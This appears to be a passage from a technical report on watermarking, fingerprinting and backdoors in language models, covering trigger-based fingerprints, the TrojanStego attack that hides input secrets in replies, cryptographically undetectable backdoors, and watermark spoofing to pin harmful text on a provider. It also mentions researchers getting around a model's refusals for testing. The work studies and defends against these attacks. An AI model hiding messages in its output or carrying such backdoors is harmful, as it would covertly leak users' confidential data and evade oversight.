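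Fine-tuning was a more serious problem for proving ownership. When Gu, Li and colleagues trained their watermarked models further on ordinary web text, the watermark disappeared. A host who fine-tuned a stolen copy for normal business reasons would unintentionally erase the evidence.

### A watermark only in French

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues confine the watermark to one kind of input in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025, revised 2026). In their main experiments, the trigger is French. The model adds a red-green watermark to its answers to French questions and answers everything else as before.

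Training uses two terms. Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities, which stay fixed, and p those of the model in training. On French text, the first term is the one from the teacher–student method:

Σₜ KL(p₀ with green tokens boosted, p)

On other text, the second term penalises any change from the original:

Σₜ Σᵥ max(p(v) − p₀(v), 0)

If the original model gave two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new one gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.1. The formula counts only increases, but probabilities add up to 1, so none can fall unless another rises, and the penalty is zero only when nothing has changed. The researchers chose this form because a watermark does damage by raising the probability of unlikely tokens.

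Training minimises the first term plus a constant times the second. Like the general backdoor formula, this sum has one part for triggered inputs and another for clean ones, but the payload is a slant in the probabilities instead of a particular response. Training used about 82 million tokens and cost roughly $6 in computing time.

To test a suspected copy, the owner asks it 1,000 French questions, such as a request to define "hypocrite", and limits each answer to 200 tokens. The owner then joins the answers and runs a single z-test on them, counting each pair of neighbouring tokens once. Gloaguen and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000, a threshold of about z = 3.1. They also adjust the denominator for pairs that begin with the same token, because those pairs depend on the same green list, and show that the test is slightly too conservative without this adjustment.

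Pooling the answers makes the test very sensitive. If all 200,000 tokens counted, a green share of 25.3 per cent would be enough to pass. Leaving out repeated pairs raises the required share, but a mark far too faint to find in any one answer could still be clear in the pooled answers.

The researchers marked three open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ran the test five times on each model in each condition. The conditions included fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics, removing half the parameters, and translating the answers into Chinese and back. The test detected the fingerprint every time and never detected it in the unmarked originals. Two older fingerprints, *Instructional Fingerprinting* and the scalable scheme with natural replies, both failed on all three models when half the parameters were removed.

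Some tests targeted this fingerprint specifically. In one, the host fine-tuned the model on French conversations, which weakened the mark in each answer, but the owner could still detect it by pooling 100 answers. In another, the host passed the answers through a paraphrasing model that other researchers had built to remove red-green watermarks. The owner then needed about 50 answers from the largest model to detect the mark. When the host told the model to answer only in English, it mostly did so, but its English answers to French questions still contained a weaker mark.

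This durability is surprising because fine-tuning erased the watermarks of Gu, Li and colleagues. Pooling and the trigger each explain part of it. Gloaguen and colleagues also trained a model to watermark all its output, and fine-tuning on English instructions or mathematics weakened that watermark much more than it weakened the French one. A likely reason is that unmarked English contradicts a rule to mark everything, whereas a model trained to mark only French already writes unmarked English.

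### What French speakers get

The fingerprint did little harm on standard benchmarks. Even on a French benchmark, scores fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. But French speakers who ask for advice or explanations would notice a difference. GPT-5-mini rated the models' answers to general French questions from 0 to 10, and the average ratings dropped from 5.1 to 3.2, from 6.5 to 5.1 and from 6.9 to 4.8. Ratings for general English questions fell by less than 0.3.

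One published answer about fixing a leaking tap recommends "un little tube PVC". A strong watermark can cause errors like this English adjective in a French sentence. Gloaguen and colleagues used δ = 4, which multiplies the weight of green tokens by about 55. In the earlier "Lima" example, that would raise the chance of a wrong token from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

A weaker mark would also have worked, at least on an unmodified copy. The researchers tried values of δ from 0.5 to 4 on one model and could detect all of them with 1,000 answers. They preferred 4 because detection then takes fewer questions. More of the mark also survives an attack at that strength, but an owner with many French customers might reasonably choose a lower value.

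The same method works for other subjects. When the trigger was mathematics, detecting the mark took more answers because the next step in a solution is often fixed. The marked model's score on a set of school mathematics problems also fell from 61 to 56 per cent. The trigger can also be harmful content. To test this, the researchers got around a small model's refusals and checked its harmful answers one at a time. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they detected the mark in half of the harmful answers and in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The model's owner could use such a mark to recognise harmful answers posted elsewhere, as well as to identify the model.

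The questions and answers also look ordinary. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to pick out suspicious questions, it flagged none of theirs, though it easily spotted the garbled queries used in *Instructional Fingerprinting*. A host that learned the trigger was French could refuse all questions in French, but it would lose its French-speaking customers.

### One token as the trigger

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried a much narrower trigger. They added a special token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to watermark whatever it wrote after that token. They generated 1,000 passages of 200 tokens with the trigger and 1,000 without. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they detected the watermark in over 95 per cent of the triggered passages and almost none of the others. They did not pool passages, so a single triggered passage was usually enough to detect the watermark.

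This is much like the "Quartz ledger:" model with a covert tag as its payload. Ordinary users would never receive marked text, so the watermark would not make their answers worse. But the trigger is easier to notice than a question in French, and a host can easily delete an unusual token from incoming messages. The researchers say any combination of tokens could be the trigger instead, with the same loss of stealth.

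In another version, one token turned the watermark on and a second turned it off. This mostly worked, but when the model's context contained a watermarked passage, the text it wrote after the second token still carried a faint watermark. The researchers suggest using such a pair of tokens to watermark only a model's reasoning or only its final answer.

One model was trained with four trigger tokens, each of which switched on a watermark with its own key. Detection fell to about 50 per cent of passages, and the detector for one key sometimes responded to text marked with another. An owner could make up for the weaker signal by pooling more answers, but this would also strengthen the false matches between keys.

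### Does 65 per cent failure contradict 100 per cent success?

Nasery, Contente and colleagues found that 65 per cent of queries to a fingerprint of this kind failed under attack, and Gloaguen and colleagues reported that their test never failed. The results are compatible because they are measures of different things.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked the first version of the method in a model with a billion parameters, whose trigger was health questions. In their attack, the host compares the model's probabilities with another model's to work out some of the green tokens for common words, then makes those tokens less likely. They asked 100 health questions and tested each 200-token answer separately, counting a query as failed if its p-value was 0.01 or more. Gloaguen and colleagues pool 1,000 answers into one test, which can succeed even if most of the answers would fail individually.

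We can roughly estimate the effect of pooling answers from the published medians. The attack raised the median p-value from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, so z for a typical answer fell from about 6.7 to 1.6, a loss of roughly three quarters of the signal. If n answers of equal length have an average z of 1.6, their pooled z is about 1.6 × √n. Four answers would give 3.2, just above the threshold that Gloaguen and colleagues use, and 100 would give 16. Repeated pairs would lower these figures somewhat, and the average z may differ from the median, but the owner has a large margin above the threshold when pooling many answers.

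Even without pooling, the owner would have strong evidence if 65 of 100 answers failed, because the other 35 would pass, compared with about one from an unmarked model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues note that asking more questions would strengthen the test, and they consider this scheme more secure than memorised replies.

The perfect score also has limits, because none of the attacks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested used the model's own probabilities to learn the green lists, and neither team ran a pooled test against that attack. Pooling can only amplify a remaining signal, so if a better attack brought the green share all the way down to 25 per cent, no number of answers would reveal the fingerprint.

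The studies disagree about whether the mark leaks into answers that should not have it. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers about mathematics, leaving out the second training term. They then asked it 1,000 questions each about code, medicine and general subjects, and found no trace of the mark. Nasery, Contente and colleagues had their health model write text from minimal prompts unrelated to health. About 35 per cent of these texts had a p-value below 0.01, compared with an expected 1 per cent for unmarked text. The difference is surprising because the second term is meant to prevent leakage, yet the model trained without it showed none. The studies used different models, triggers, prompts and versions of the method, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

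Leakage would let a host study the watermark without knowing the trigger. The owner's test could also reveal the trigger, since a thousand French questions from one account would look strange on a mainly English service. An owner who needed only a few dozen answers could spread the French questions over several weeks and mix them with questions in other languages.

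## Hidden messages in output and the limits of finding them

An owner can use the French watermark only to confirm that a model is the marked one. To identify which licensed copy leaked, a tag has to carry a message. Message size is measured in bits, each a yes-or-no choice.

An owner could tell copies of a model apart by training each one to respond to a different subset of m secret triggers. There are 2ᵐ subsets, so ten triggers can distinguish 1,024 copies. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, describe a payload that might suit this purpose. After training on about 50 examples, their models answered "Sure" almost every time a prompt ended with a chosen word, and they suggest that a provider could use a secret list of such words to prove where a model came from. They were studying an attack, and the word also made some open models comply with harmful requests, so an owner would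 need a version without that effect.

Using all 1,024 patterns would be unwise. One of them is ten noes, which an unmarked model would also give, and a single misread reply turns one customer's pattern into another's. If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the owner would blame the wrong customer in about one test in ten. Error-correcting codes can reduce this risk by adding triggers. With 20 triggers, 1,024 patterns can be chosen so that any two differ in at least six places. The owner can then identify the right customer despite two wrong replies, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 1,000.

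### Leaking a secret through ordinary text

A model can also hide a message in the wording of a single reply. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of messages in things that look ordinary. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for an anonymous email begging a professor for an easier exam, and receives one that secretly contains the student's initials. In tests on GPT-2, a small early model, the method hid about 4 bits in 20 tokens and 18 bits in 100, enough to distinguish about 260,000 users. Zamir also notes that a model running offline could leak private information this way to anyone who later reads its replies.

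In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of leak. The attacker trains an open model to hide parts of its input in its replies, then publishes it as a tool for summarising documents or answering email. A company downloads the model and runs it on confidential files. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's prompts or computers, only to text the company publishes or its reply to an innocent email. Unlike a watermark, which carries information the owner chose, the hidden message comes from the user's own documents, and the user sends it without knowing. The model hides the information during normal use, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a secret trigger.

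The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral, to hide four-letter secrets (32 bits in standard computer text). They recovered the whole secret from Llama's replies 87 per cent of the time. The abstract describes this as accuracy on held-out prompts, but the detailed results show that the model had seen the prompts in training and only the secrets were new. On new prompts, the models' success rates were between 52 and 60 per cent. A majority vote over three replies raised Ministral's rate on prompts seen in training from 78 to 97 per cent.

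The prompts in these tests had a label marking the secret. When the researchers put the secret in the middle of a long passage, only 71 per cent of the bits were correct, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. If the errors were independent, all 32 bits would be correct only about twice in 100,000 attempts. Real confidential documents are more like the long passage, so the 87 per cent figure probably overstates the current danger.

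Meier and colleagues call paraphrasing an effective defence, but they infer this from how the method works and did not run a paraphraser on the replies. Each replaced token has an even chance of corrupting the bit it carries, and each added or deleted token misaligns all the bits after it. By this reasoning, replacing one token in ten would leave a 32-bit secret intact about 19 per cent of the time. But the models repeat the secret throughout a reply, and about 96 per cent of Llama's bits were still correct in the third repetition. Light editing may therefore not be enough, because the attacker needs only one unedited copy.

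Further training on clean examples was a more reliable defence. After about 1,500 examples, the researchers could no longer recover any complete secret, and after 7,000 they could recover the bits no more accurately than by guessing.

Annotators who knew what to look for could often spot the altered replies too. They classified about 80 per cent of single replies correctly, and 86 to 91 per cent when comparing an altered reply with a clean one. Odd spellings and capital letters were common clues. The abstract says the models "can evade human detection", which may be true for unsuspecting readers, but the study did not test such readers.

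### Watermarks that leave no trace without the key

The odd spellings appear because the method sometimes rules out the word the model would have chosen. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved that a text watermark can avoid this problem. Their scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and alters only the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens.

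Text can be treated as a string of 0s and 1s, with p as the model's probability that the next bit is 1. Ordinary software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is no larger than p. Watermarking software computes u from a secret key instead. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, so each word seems to appear exactly as often as it would without the watermark.

Someone with the key can recompute every u and check whether the text follows them. Each bit scores ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a 0. Unmarked text averages 1 per bit, while marked text averages

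1 + ln 2 × H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain the choice was. When p is 0.5, the average is 1.69. When p is 0.99, it is only 1.06, so an almost certain answer like "Lima" carries very little of the mark.

Using the same numbers for every reply would reveal the watermark, because the same question would always get the same answer. The full scheme therefore generates the opening of each reply with real randomness, then combines that opening with the key to compute the numbers for the rest.

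The definition of "undetectable" gives the observer a lot of freedom. The observer can question the original model M and a second model, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers, and has to decide whether the second is another copy of M or the version Wₖ, marked with key k. Let D be the observer's procedure, which outputs 1 for "marked". The watermark is undetectable if every efficient D satisfies

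| Pr[D(M, M) = 1] − Pr[D(M, Wₖ) = 1] | ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other inverse power of λ as the key gets longer. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of λ. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

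A watermark that meets this standard can't noticeably reduce the quality of the text. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that any efficient measure of quality that showed a drop would also detect the watermark. The red-green scheme doesn't meet the standard, and according to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), neither does any other watermark that changes the model's probabilities.

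Hiding a watermark depends on the observer having limited computing power, since an observer with unlimited time could try every key. Christ and colleagues prove that such a search would expose any useful watermark. They also prove that text with too little randomness can't carry an undetectable watermark.

An undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove. Paraphrasing can erase this one, and Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable if users can dictate how a reply begins. But they estimated that their general removal method would raise the cost of an 8,000-token GPT-4 reply from 48 cents to $960 at 2023 prices.

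### Newer schemes need newer assumptions

Later schemes survive more editing by replacing the random numbers with a pseudorandom code, which looks random without the key but lets the key holder correct errors. The security of the first such codes relied partly on the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that it is hard to solve certain systems of equations when some of the given answers are wrong. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) uses a different and fairly new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which is roughly that certain codes look random after their positions and symbols are secretly scrambled and some noise is added.

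Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, examined how secure these codes are at realistic lengths. They report that another team had detected a watermark of the first kind with about four million (2²²) operations, which is trivial for a computer. For the newer kind, they devised a test that compares pairs of replies and counts the positions where the hidden codes agree. The test doesn't need the key, because the secret scrambling is the same in every reply and so doesn't change the count.

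For 300-word replies, the researchers calculate that the test would need between 2²⁹ and 2⁵⁸ replies marked with the same key. The lower figure is about 540 million, and the observer would have to compare every pair of replies and know which word choices carry the code. The attack is hardly practical, but the number of replies it needs is far below the researchers' security target of 2¹²⁸. Meeting that target against this test would require replies of about 1,000 to 1,600 words with GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 with Llama-2-7B.

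The test does not disprove the conjecture, which concerns what happens as the codes get longer. It also does not affect the 2023 scheme, which needs only one-way functions. But a theorem's guarantee of undetectability may be much weaker for a short chatbot answer than for a long report.

### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved similar results about classifiers a year before the watermark paper, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The altered digits are the trigger and the approval is the payload.

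The first of the two main results covers a bank that can submit applications and see the decisions but can't look inside the model. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. A valid signature in the application switches the decision. The bank can't find a single application on which the backdoored model and a clean one differ, and seeing some triggered applications doesn't help it make new ones. The method works for any classifier and, like the 2023 watermark, requires only that one-way functions exist. But a bank that could read the model's code might notice the signature check.

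The second result shows that even if the bank has all the parameters and the training data, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. This is because the company changes only the random numbers used in training, and the changed numbers still look random. The proofs assume that it is hard either to solve certain lattice problems, which also underlie much post-quantum cryptography, or to find a small hidden pattern in a large random network. They apply only to simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random features. Because the company adds the same secret change to every input, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the trigger and copy it.

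Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the lattice-based version, which is that someone without the key can do at least as well as the key holder at finding small changes that fool the model. They propose a different backdoor for deeper networks, with a key that reveals pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but finding one without the key is infeasible. The backdoored and clean models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help distinguish them.

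Christ and colleagues' proof rules that out for a watermark with a short key and many replies. The trainer could also use the new backdoor to prove ownership by revealing a pair that nobody else could have found, which a judge can check with two queries. However, the network's first layer must be random and stay fixed throughout training, and the later layers must meet further restrictions. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions.

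| Result | What the observer can examine | Limit on computing power | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark of Christ and colleagues | Replies from the original and the suspected model | Efficient methods only | Any language model, when the reply has enough randomness |
| Signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | The model's decisions | Efficient methods only | Any classifier |
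| Random-feature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues | All parameters and training data | Efficient methods only | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues | All parameters | None for recognising a marked model | Networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers |

The watermark theorem covers secrecy in the text, which doesn't imply the secrecy in the model that the backdoor theorems cover, or the reverse. A host that copied the watermarking software along with the model could find the key in the code, even though the text would reveal nothing. A perfectly hidden backdoor could have an insult as its payload, which everyone would notice once the trigger appeared. An owner who wants a covert tag that no host can find needs it to be undetectable in both the text and the model.

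### What a trained language model can hide

Cryptographers have extended the backdoor results to language models, but not in a form that developers could use. One extension, described in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the clean models in that work have to contain scrambled programs, so they don't resemble normal models. Another approach builds cryptographic functions into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient method can trigger such a backdoor without its secret, even with full access to the parameters, but someone inspecting them might still be able to tell that the backdoor is there.

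The tags in earlier sections came from training, which gives weaker guarantees that they will stay hidden. A model that has learned to favour green tokens has different probabilities from the original, so its watermark is detectable in the strict sense. For example, GPT-5-mini rated the watermarked model's French answers lower, so comparing its ratings of the two models would reveal the mark. A host with a stolen copy usually has no unmarked original to compare it with, so the tag may still go unnoticed.

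An owner can't easily solve this by training the model to imitate the undetectable watermark. That scheme generates its numbers with a function designed to look random to any efficient method that lacks the key, and ordinary training is such a method. Gu and colleagues' student models struggled to learn even green lists that depended on two previous tokens.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a similar limit for triggers. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or not. If the model learns to recognise new triggers, the training procedure has found the rule that defines them from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

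Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving them lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggered from ordinary lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models did no better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

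The theorem does not cover an owner who writes a rule into the parameters by hand or uses a secret key to choose the training inputs. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. A host with a stolen model usually has none, and having all the parameters doesn't automatically provide them. The trigger may therefore stay secret because the host doesn't know which inputs to study, although practical scanners can sometimes find candidate triggers.

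## Forged watermarks and false claims of ownership

Someone can forge a text watermark without learning its key. Researchers use the term spoofing for producing text that passes as another model's watermarked output. If a racist article contains a well-known chatbot's watermark, people who test the article for watermarks may blame the chatbot's provider, although the chatbot didn't write it. An attacker who wants to embarrass a provider can use spoofing instead of an insult backdoor.

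*RLSpoofer* (2026) lists three ways to forge a watermark: making small edits to genuine watermarked text, querying the watermark detector repeatedly while writing, and training a model to imitate the watermark. Only the second requires the provider to let outsiders use the detector.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the mark

A watermark has to survive some editing, or anyone could remove it by changing a few words. But an edit that small can also reverse what a text means, sometimes just by adding the word "not". In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the average 200-token passage had a z-score of about 8.4. Replacing ten of its tokens lowers the number of green-list tokens by at most 20, so the z-score stays at 5.6 or more, well above the usual detection threshold of 4.

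*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) gives examples in which editing one token makes a whole passage false. A detector that tolerates edits can't identify which token the attacker changed, so the paper concludes that robust watermarks are unsuitable on their own as proof of authenticity.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of such an edit in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*. The original text praises a prize-winner called K.G. as "a problem-solver". The altered version calls K.G. "a troublemaker" with a "questionable character", but the share of green words falls only from 95 to 85 per cent. In *Bileve*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed a few words in a list of ways in which people are better than cats so that it compared men with women instead, and z fell from 10.9 to 10.5.

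This kind of forgery requires little skill and only one genuine answer from the model. But the attacker has to start from text the model will produce, which limits what the forged text can be about.

### Learning to write with someone else's mark

Someone who imitates a watermark can forge it in text on any subject. Watermarked text contains the favoured word choices more often than ordinary text does, so software given enough samples can estimate which choices the watermark favours and generate new text that uses them just as often.

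Gu and colleagues, who had trained one model to reproduce another's watermark from its text alone, tested whether the same method could produce harmful text with another model's watermark. They used a watermarked copy of Llama 2-Chat 7B, which gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions, and trained a less cautious model, Alpaca-7B, on its answers. Alpaca then answered 71 per cent of the toxic questions harmfully, down from 80 per cent before the training. These harmful answers had a median length of 593 tokens and a median p-value of 0.002 in the test for Llama's watermark.

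A p-value of 0.002 is suggestive, but it corresponds to a z of about 2.9, which wouldn't pass a strict test. The evidence was weaker in 200-token extracts, where the median p-value was 0.04. Several forgeries are more dangerous than one, since three typical answers pooled would have a z of about 5. Gu and colleagues conclude that people should use watermarks to recognise machine-written text, but not to blame a particular model for it.

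Stronger forgeries came soon afterwards. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. They compared these with ordinary text to estimate which tokens the watermark favoured, then steered another model towards those tokens. About 10,000 answers would have worked nearly as well. They counted a forgery as successful only if a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 accepted it and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10.

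When Mistral-7B wrote the forgeries, which averaged about 450 tokens, between 80 and 86 per cent met both conditions. The target was a version of the red-green scheme that other researchers had considered safe from spoofing. Forgery worked just as well on harmful subjects. One victim model refused every harmful request, yet 87 per cent of the harmful texts forged in its name succeeded. A version whose green lists depended on the sum of three previous tokens was harder to forge, with success rates between 54 and 77 per cent, but its watermark was easier to remove by paraphrasing.

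Jovanović and colleagues also point out that some watermarks contain a customer's identity, so a forger could incriminate a particular user. They knew of no company using a text watermark at the time and considered the danger hypothetical. The danger is less hypothetical now that Google watermarks text from its Gemini models.

### How well forging works now

Later tests had mixed results. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 watermarked answers, measured how its word preferences had changed, and applied a stronger version of those changes to another model. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector accepted 51 per cent of forged book reports when the victim model was a Llama with 8 billion parameters, and 97 per cent when it was one with 3 billion. It accepted only 65 and 74 per cent of the genuine watermarked reports, respectively.

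The forgeries passed more often than the genuine text, which is a little suspicious. An and colleagues judged quality only by perplexity, which is also low for repetitive text. Their forgeries of the smaller model had a perplexity of 2.4, compared with 4.3 for its genuine text, so some may have been dull and repetitive. The paper also gives both 85 and 64 per cent as the success rate for what appears to be the same test on creative writing.

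An and colleagues also forged SynthID, the method behind Google's watermark, on the same Llama models. The detector accepted at least 80 per cent of the forged creative writing but only 8 and 1 per cent of the forged book reports, compared with 2 and 3 per cent of text with no watermark. The paper's claim of a "universal ability" to imitate watermarks is therefore too strong. When the victim models came from other families, the detector accepted between 35 and 42 per cent of the forgeries.

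In the most recent comparison, a small one published in *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two forging methods on four settings of the red-green watermark, with 100 texts each and a detector set to a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. The detector accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the texts forged with De-Mark, which queries the victim model about individual word choices, but only 47 to 64 per cent were both accepted and of reasonable quality. The method of Jovanović and colleagues hardly worked, though the people running it and the models were different from those in the original work.

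| Forging method | Tested by | Forged texts accepted | Accepted and of good quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | Its designers | Not given separately | 80–86% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | An and colleagues | 4–28% | Not measured |
| Jovanović and colleagues | *MarkSec* | 0–1% | 0% |
| De-Mark, without access to the victim's probabilities | An and colleagues | 70–90% | Not measured |
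| De-Mark | *MarkSec* | 98–100% | 47–64% |
| *DITTO* | Its designers | 51–97% | Not measured |

The studies used different models, texts and thresholds, so the rows can't be compared directly. But a method whose results range from over 80 per cent to zero clearly depends a lot on the setting. Two independent teams have now made De-Mark work, which is the best evidence that someone can forge a red-green watermark. The evidence on SynthID comes from one team and one kind of writing, and none of these experiments attacked a company's live chatbot.

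### Detecting a forgery

A forger who has learned a watermark from a limited sample can tell which words are green in common phrases, because those appear in the sample many times, but has to guess for rare phrases. The genuine software has the key, so it applies the watermark the same way to both.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, turned this into a test. Let S be the correlation, across the T tokens of a suspicious text, between a token's colour and how common the short phrase ending in it is. A simple test would treat any correlation as a sign of forgery, but genuine text can have some too. When only one word fits, the phrase is usually a common one, and the watermark has little influence on the choice. The provider therefore has its real model write a comparison text of T′ tokens from the same opening, with correlation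 S′, and calculates

Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′)

If the suspicious text is genuine, Z should behave like a standard normal variable. With 500 tokens in each text, the two correlations must differ by about 0.16 before the provider can call the text forged with a 1 per cent risk of error. With 3,000 tokens, a difference of 0.07 is enough.

At that error rate, the test caught 91 to 100 per cent of forgeries with 3,000 tokens of text, but only 16 to 62 per cent with 500. A single forged article would therefore often escape detection, but the provider could detect a campaign of forged posts from one source by joining the posts together. The researchers tested the forgery methods of Gu and colleagues and of Jovanović and colleagues, and they expect that a forger who chose what to learn more carefully might leave fewer traces.

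The test does not help against altered genuine text, because nearly all of that text came from the watermarking software. The researchers also checked that ordinary human editing does not cause extra false alarms. *DualGuard* (2025) describes a watermark meant to detect this kind of alteration by finding where the model's harmless text ends and the added malicious text begins.

### Marks that depend on the meaning

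Liu and colleagues made the green list depend on the meaning of the whole text. They trained a small model to give similar lists for a text and its paraphrase, but very different lists if someone reverses the sentiment or inserts hate speech, so these malicious edits destroy the watermark. The provider needs a complete text to compute the list, so it first generates an ordinary answer and then has the model rewrite it with the watermark.

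They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. After they inserted hate speech, four other watermarks still had AUCs of 96 to 100 per cent, so anyone relying on the detector would have attributed the hate speech to the model. Their own watermark had an AUC of 19 to 34 per cent, so the altered text usually scored lower than ordinary writing. After harmless paraphrasing, its AUC was 67 to 81 per cent, within the range of the other methods, though none did especially well.

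Training covered hate speech and changes of sentiment. A false fact may be harder to catch, because swapping Lima for Cusco doesn't change a sentence's tone or subject.

### Signatures

A digital signature protects much better against forgery, since only the holder of the private key can produce one. Zhou and colleagues hide the signature in the text itself. In their experiments, the first 44 tokens serve as the message, and the choice of words in the next 256 tokens encodes its signature. Anyone can check the signature with a public key. With an ordinary watermark, the public often has to trust the provider's own detector, and the provider could lie about the result.

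But a signature breaks as soon as someone edits the text. When the researchers changed 10 per cent of the tokens, a signature alone identified none of the texts. *Bileve* therefore adds a statistical signal that tolerates editing, which still identified more than 99 per cent of them. Together, the two checks can distinguish five situations.

| Signature | Statistical signal | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
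| Valid | Not tested, because nobody disputes the text | The model wrote the text |
| Valid | Unusually weak in one part | Someone replaced words there without breaking the signature |
| Valid | Normal, but the content is harmful | The model probably wrote it, and its safety training needs work |
| Invalid | Present | The text came from the model, but someone has altered it |
| Invalid | Absent | The text came from somewhere else |

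The fourth row is less certain than it looks, because checking the statistical signal requires the random numbers behind it, and anyone who has those could presumably write new text to match. An invalid signature still shows that the provider didn't produce that exact wording. It doesn't show that the original was harmless, since a user could invalidate the signature on an offensive answer by changing one word.

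### Forged marks and insult backdoors

Unlike an insult triggered by a backdoor, text with a forged watermark doesn't come from the provider's model, but the provider may find this harder to prove.

| | Insult backdoor | Imitated watermark | Altered watermarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way into the training data or parameters | Thousands of the model's answers | One of the model's answers |
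| Who wrote the offensive words | The provider's model | Another model | The attacker, inside the model's text |
| Evidence left behind | Anyone with the trigger can reproduce the insult | The forged text, which the provider's model may refuse to write | The forged text, and perhaps a record of the original |
| The provider's best answer | Admit the output and show that it depends on a trigger | Test for signs of imitation, if there is enough text | Produce the original, or show that the signature fails |

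A forger only has to be a customer, while an attacker planting a backdoor has to compromise the model or something that went into it. A backdoor also leaves better evidence, because investigators who learn the trigger can reproduce the insult repeatedly and look for its cause. They can't reproduce a forged article this way, and their failure to do so proves little, because chatbots rarely give the same long answer twice.

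A forged mark harms a provider only if somebody tests for it and believes the result. A fake screenshot would convince casual readers just as well. If only the provider has a detector, an accuser has to ask the accused company whether the text is its own. Publishing the detector would solve that problem but would also let forgers check their work. When Jovanović and colleagues kept the best of five attempts, their success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

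The possibility of forgery also lets a company disown objectionable text that its model did write, by claiming that someone faked the watermark. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a case in which Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Elon Musk's statements about self-driving cars might be deepfakes, a suggestion the court viewed with suspicion.

### Claiming somebody else's model

Ownership tests can fail in a similar way, because a model may give the "right" secret answers to someone who had no part in making it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how this could work with image classifiers. The false claimant leaves the classifier unchanged but alters pictures of apples, almost invisibly, until the classifier labels each one "airplane". The claimant then presents them as secret pictures planted during training.

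A false claimant can even more easily collect odd replies from a chatbot and call them a fingerprint. Russinovich and colleagues use a hash function to choose the replies, which makes finding a match take longer but not impossible. If a model matches each assigned reply with probability 1/256 and two matches out of ten are enough, a false claimant would succeed after trying about 1,500 lists of ten questions on average, or 15,000 questions.

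The remedy is the prior commitment that Adi and colleagues proposed for pictures. The claimant can combine the secret list with a long random number, hash the combination and publish the hash with a date. The random number prevents other people from checking guesses at the list against the published hash. Finding a different list with the same hash is infeasible, so the claimant can't swap in replies found later.

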